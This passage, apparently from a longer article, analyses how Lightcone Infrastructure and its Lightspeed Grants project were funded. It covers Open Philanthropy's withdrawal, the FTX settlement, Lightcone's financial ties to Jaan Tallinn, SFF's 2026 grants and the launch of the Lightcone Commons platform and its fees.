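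LessWrong's funding then ended too, for a different reason. In his 2024 fundraising post, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Habryka explained that Good Ventures would no longer accept recommendations to fund Lightcone because it was avoiding almost anything that involved building the rationality community. He thought most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff still considered LessWrong well worth funding. Eli Rose, who had worked on several of Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, largely agreed about LessWrong but had no strong view about Lightcone's other projects. Rose wrote that Good Ventures withdrew before Open Philanthropy had decided whether to continue. Open Philanthropy had declined to support Lightspeed before Good Ventures changed its policy, so the change explains the loss of LessWrong's funding but not the Lightspeed decision.

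The other obstacle was a lawsuit. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022, had supported Lightcone through its charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, and its bankruptcy estate sued to get the money back. Lightcone settled for $1.7 million, which Habryka described as around half of what it had received. Legal fees took another 15% of that money, or about $500,000, roughly what he wanted for a year of Lightspeed. The case also took up most of his energy in 2023, and he said that distributing millions of dollars "didn't combine very well" with being sued. A donor might also have hesitated to join a round whose operator was in court over earlier donations.

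These reasons are credible, but Habryka did not explain why Tallinn could not have paid the running costs, or why Lightcone could not have charged donors a fee. A 5% fee on the $9.62 million would have raised about $481,000, almost exactly the amount he needed. Lightspeed also had to compete with Lightcone's other work. Lightcone later posted a $2.7 million budget on Manifund, with $1.4 million for LessWrong and related websites, $0.9 million for the venue, $0.4 million for overheads and no separate line for grantmaking.

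In the 2024 fundraising post, Habryka wrote that Lightcone had run Lightspeed Grants "earlier this year", which could suggest a second round after the known one in 2023. This was probably a slip, since he still spoke of a single round in his later comments. He also said there that he was interested in picking the project up again but unsure how sustainable it would be.

### The exchange with Moskovitz

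In 2024, Habryka raised his complaint about Open Philanthropy with Moskovitz in a public discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. He said Lightspeed's explicit purpose had been to build a product that let funders "beyond Jaan" distribute money. It had also made Tallinn's giving more varied and effective, but Habryka did not expect the big gains to come from that. He had asked Open Philanthropy to pay for development and operations, not grants. He replied "Basically" when someone asked whether the hope was to attract very large donors from outside the community.

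Habryka gave that account a year after the round, when he had a reason to stress the part of the project that Moskovitz might like. But it matches the appeal for more donors that he made at the launch. He did not name anyone besides Tallinn who had given through the round, though a second donor would have been a good example of what he was describing.

Habryka conceded that it was "not a crazy decision" for Open Philanthropy to think Tallinn better placed to pay for this work. Tallinn was the main user of the software, and a better way of choosing his grants was worth money to him. But if he had paid for it, a project meant to reduce the field's reliance on Tallinn would itself have relied on him. A second donor had more reason to pay than Tallinn's share of the grants would suggest, because most of the benefit would go to donors who had not yet joined.

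Habryka was more bothered by the discouragement he had sensed over several years, mainly in casual conversations with Open Philanthropy staff and people close to them. He had the strong impression that they considered his work on SFF and Lightspeed a waste of time and money. By his account, Open Philanthropy never asked how much he needed. After six months of delays, it told him that it would fund only LessWrong, while he was still expecting to send more of his plans. His best guess was that it had never seriously considered the request.

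Moskovitz wrote that he and Habryka both wanted more varied funding, and that having Good Ventures as the sole funder hindered this and caused other problems. He was sorry to hear that Open Philanthropy "may have actively dissuaded" Habryka. He agreed that people had recently lost valuable time and energy, which he regretted, and said he would "accept a good deal of responsibility". He expected the search for other donors to benefit the field in the long run.

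He also said he had not pressed the matter earlier because, when FTX appeared, a wider group of funders seemed to him to be forming. After FTX collapsed, he became "quite fixated" on the subject again. Another commenter replied that two big funders had never been enough. Moskovitz said he had seen FTX as momentum rather than a sufficient answer, and that it no longer felt true that there would be more donors tomorrow.

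Moskovitz's reply is good evidence of what he wanted, but weaker evidence of what happened inside Open Philanthropy. The phrase "may have" leaves open whether the staff discouraged Habryka. Moskovitz also took responsibility for lost time in general, but did not say that refusing Lightspeed was a mistake.

### Lightcone's own dependence on Tallinn

Lightcone received nothing from Lightspeed Grants. Habryka later explained that he had not felt comfortable applying, because he thought that running a funding system that also funded its operator invited corruption and bad incentives. For a similar reason, Lightcone never applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, where he helped choose the grants. He wrote in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* that working on other people's funding reduced the number of places that could fund Lightcone.

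That rule meant Lightspeed's evaluators didn't have to judge Lightcone, but Tallinn could still fund Lightcone. In the same half-year, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended that he give Lightcone $410,000, including a $250,000 speculation grant already awarded. With the $1,733,000 from the first half of 2023, the Fund's recommendations for Tallinn's grants to Lightcone that year totaled $2,143,000.

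Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and Jed McCaleb, another cryptocurrency entrepreneur, also gave Lightcone $1 million each in 2023. But Tallinn's share grew as institutional funders left. Habryka estimated very roughly that two thirds of Lightcone's 2022 funding had come from sources that later dropped out completely, leaving SFF as the only large one.

Tallinn and Survival and Flourishing .Com (SFC) also provided $1.7 million for the FTX settlement. They treated part of this as an advance on later donations. Tallinn expected to pay only half of what SFF recommended for Lightcone until the amount held back reached $1.29 million.

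This makes the grant list misleading as a record of payments. For 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $661,000 for Lightcone and, marked separately, another $650,000. The second amount is almost certainly a promise to match other people's donations, because Lightcone had applied for 25% matching on up to $2.6 million, and 25% of that is exactly $650,000. The repayment deal cut the matching rate to 12.5%, which lowered the maximum match to $325,000. If the deal also halved the $661,000, Lightcone could get at most about $656,000 of the $1,311,000 listed.

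Tallinn is also Lightcone's lender. Lightcone paid $16.5 million for the Rose Garden Inn, which it renamed Lighthaven. It has described the loan on the property as a $20 million mortgage from Tallinn, which also covered about $3.5 million of the renovation. The interest is $1 million a year. In late 2024, Lightcone negotiated a delay of about four months on one payment, so it owed $2 million in interest over the following twelve months. Habryka told donors that failing to pay would leave the organisation close to bankruptcy.

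When Lightcone ran Lightspeed, the round's main funder was also one of Lightcone's largest donors and held the mortgage on its campus. An operator in that position has a strong reason to keep him happy, and might choose evaluators who share his taste or avoid criticising how he gives. Lightcone had the opportunity to choose such evaluators because it picked them together with its funders.

There is no sign, however, that Tallinn used the loan or the donations to influence who got a Lightspeed grant. He had no need to, because the rules already gave funders the final say. Lightcone's financial dependence on Tallinn matters more for other donors. Someone joining with $500,000 would have wanted to know that Lightcone would treat them fairly if they and Tallinn disagreed, and Lightcone could not reassure them by saying it was financially independent of him.

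Habryka said that around half of SFF's evaluators usually have to stand aside when it considers Lightcone, because so many of them are friends of his or his colleagues. He presented this as a reason that Lightcone gets less money than it otherwise would. It also gives SFF some protection against favouritism, which makes its recommendations more credible, though the remaining evaluators are still advising a donor who has a large loan to Lightcone.

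### More donors by 2026

Moskovitz has since become a donor through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF credits 70 of the 115 entries on its 2026 list to Tallinn and Moskovitz together, and the other 45 to Tallinn alone. The joint entries list the amounts in the same order as the names. The totals below keep Tallinn's apparent matching pledges separate because they depend on what other people give.

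| SFF's 2026 list | Tallinn | Tallinn's apparent matching pledges | Moskovitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 115 entries | $25.1 million | $9.0 million | $29.0 million |
| Lightcone's general support | $178,000 | $493,000 | $3,011,000 |

This is a large change, because SFF had only one funder in 2025. Two years after Habryka had given up on money from Moskovitz's foundation, Lightcone was due the largest amount from Moskovitz of any organisation on the list. That amount was more than four times the most it could get from Tallinn. Lightcone still owes Tallinn the mortgage, but it no longer depends on him for most of its institutional grants.

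SFF's matching pledges are another attempt to bring in donors. The *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* gives "diversifying the funding landscape" as one of the pledges' goals. The pledges reward an organisation for finding its own supporters, whereas Lightspeed had tried to bring donors into a shared process.

Habryka returned to the shared process in 2026. He discussed his plans for a better S-Process platform with Chen in *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, then launched it that summer as Lightcone Commons. It is the closest thing to a revival of Lightspeed Grants, but has a broader purpose. It keeps Lightspeed's choice of evaluators and its fast grants, and Habryka planned a round every three months.

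Habryka was much more open about the donors this time. His launch post, *Lightcone Commons* (2026), gives a tentative list with an amount for each.

| Funder in the first round | Expected amount |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10 million, if others gave $10 million |
| Dustin Moskovitz | about $5 million |
| First anonymous donor | at least $3 million |
| Second anonymous donor | at least $2 million |
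| Long-Term Future Fund | about $2 million |
| ARM Fund, which supports work on AI risk | about $2 million |
| Timothy Telleen-Lawton | about $200,000 |
| Andreas Stuhlmüller | about $100,000 |

The donors other than Tallinn add up to $14.3 million, enough to meet his condition. But two of them, the Long-Term Future Fund and the ARM Fund, have ties to the people running the platform. Habryka has long been a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which has also received grants from Tallinn, and the ARM Fund became a Lightcone programme in 2025. Without the two funds the total is $10.3 million, only just enough to meet the condition, and without Moskovitz as well it is $5.3 million. The two anonymous donors may be the best sign of progress, since they could be new to this kind of giving, but nobody outside can check whether they are.

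Tallinn's condition gave other donors a good reason to join, because their first $10 million would release $10 million more. Much still depended on him, since he was to provide about 41% of the expected money, compared with all or nearly all of it at Lightspeed.

The platform divides the cost of a grant among donors in proportion to their total budgets, which gives smaller donors better terms. Someone with $200,000 who wants to fund the same project as Tallinn, with $10 million, pays about 2% of the cost and can spend the rest of their budget elsewhere.

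Unlike Lightspeed, the platform also has a way to pay for itself. Donors pay 3% to Lightcone and 2% to the evaluators on top of their grants, with discounts for large sums. Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the first evaluators, wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that the organisers expected about $20 million in grants. At the full rates, that would bring Lightcone $600,000 and the evaluators $400,000. Four rounds of that size a year would earn Lightcone far more than the $500,000 Habryka had wanted for Lightspeed, though running the new platform also involves more work. The 3% covers final checks, contracts and sending out the money, a service for which Lightcone once needed an outside fiscal sponsor.

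The new platform's fee changes evaluators' incentives. At Lightspeed they earned $20,000 regardless of what the funders thought of them. On the new platform, an evaluator who directs $5 million earns $100,000 before any discount, and one whom no donor trusts earns nothing. The fee rewards evaluators for explaining their reasoning well, but also for agreeing with the donor who has the most money, who was expected to be Tallinn in the first round.

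Lightcone Commons has since announced that its first-round grants are decided. The amounts in Habryka's launch list were expectations, and donors could change them or leave until they approved the final allocation. They then had two months to pay, and Lightcone would bar anyone who didn't from future rounds.
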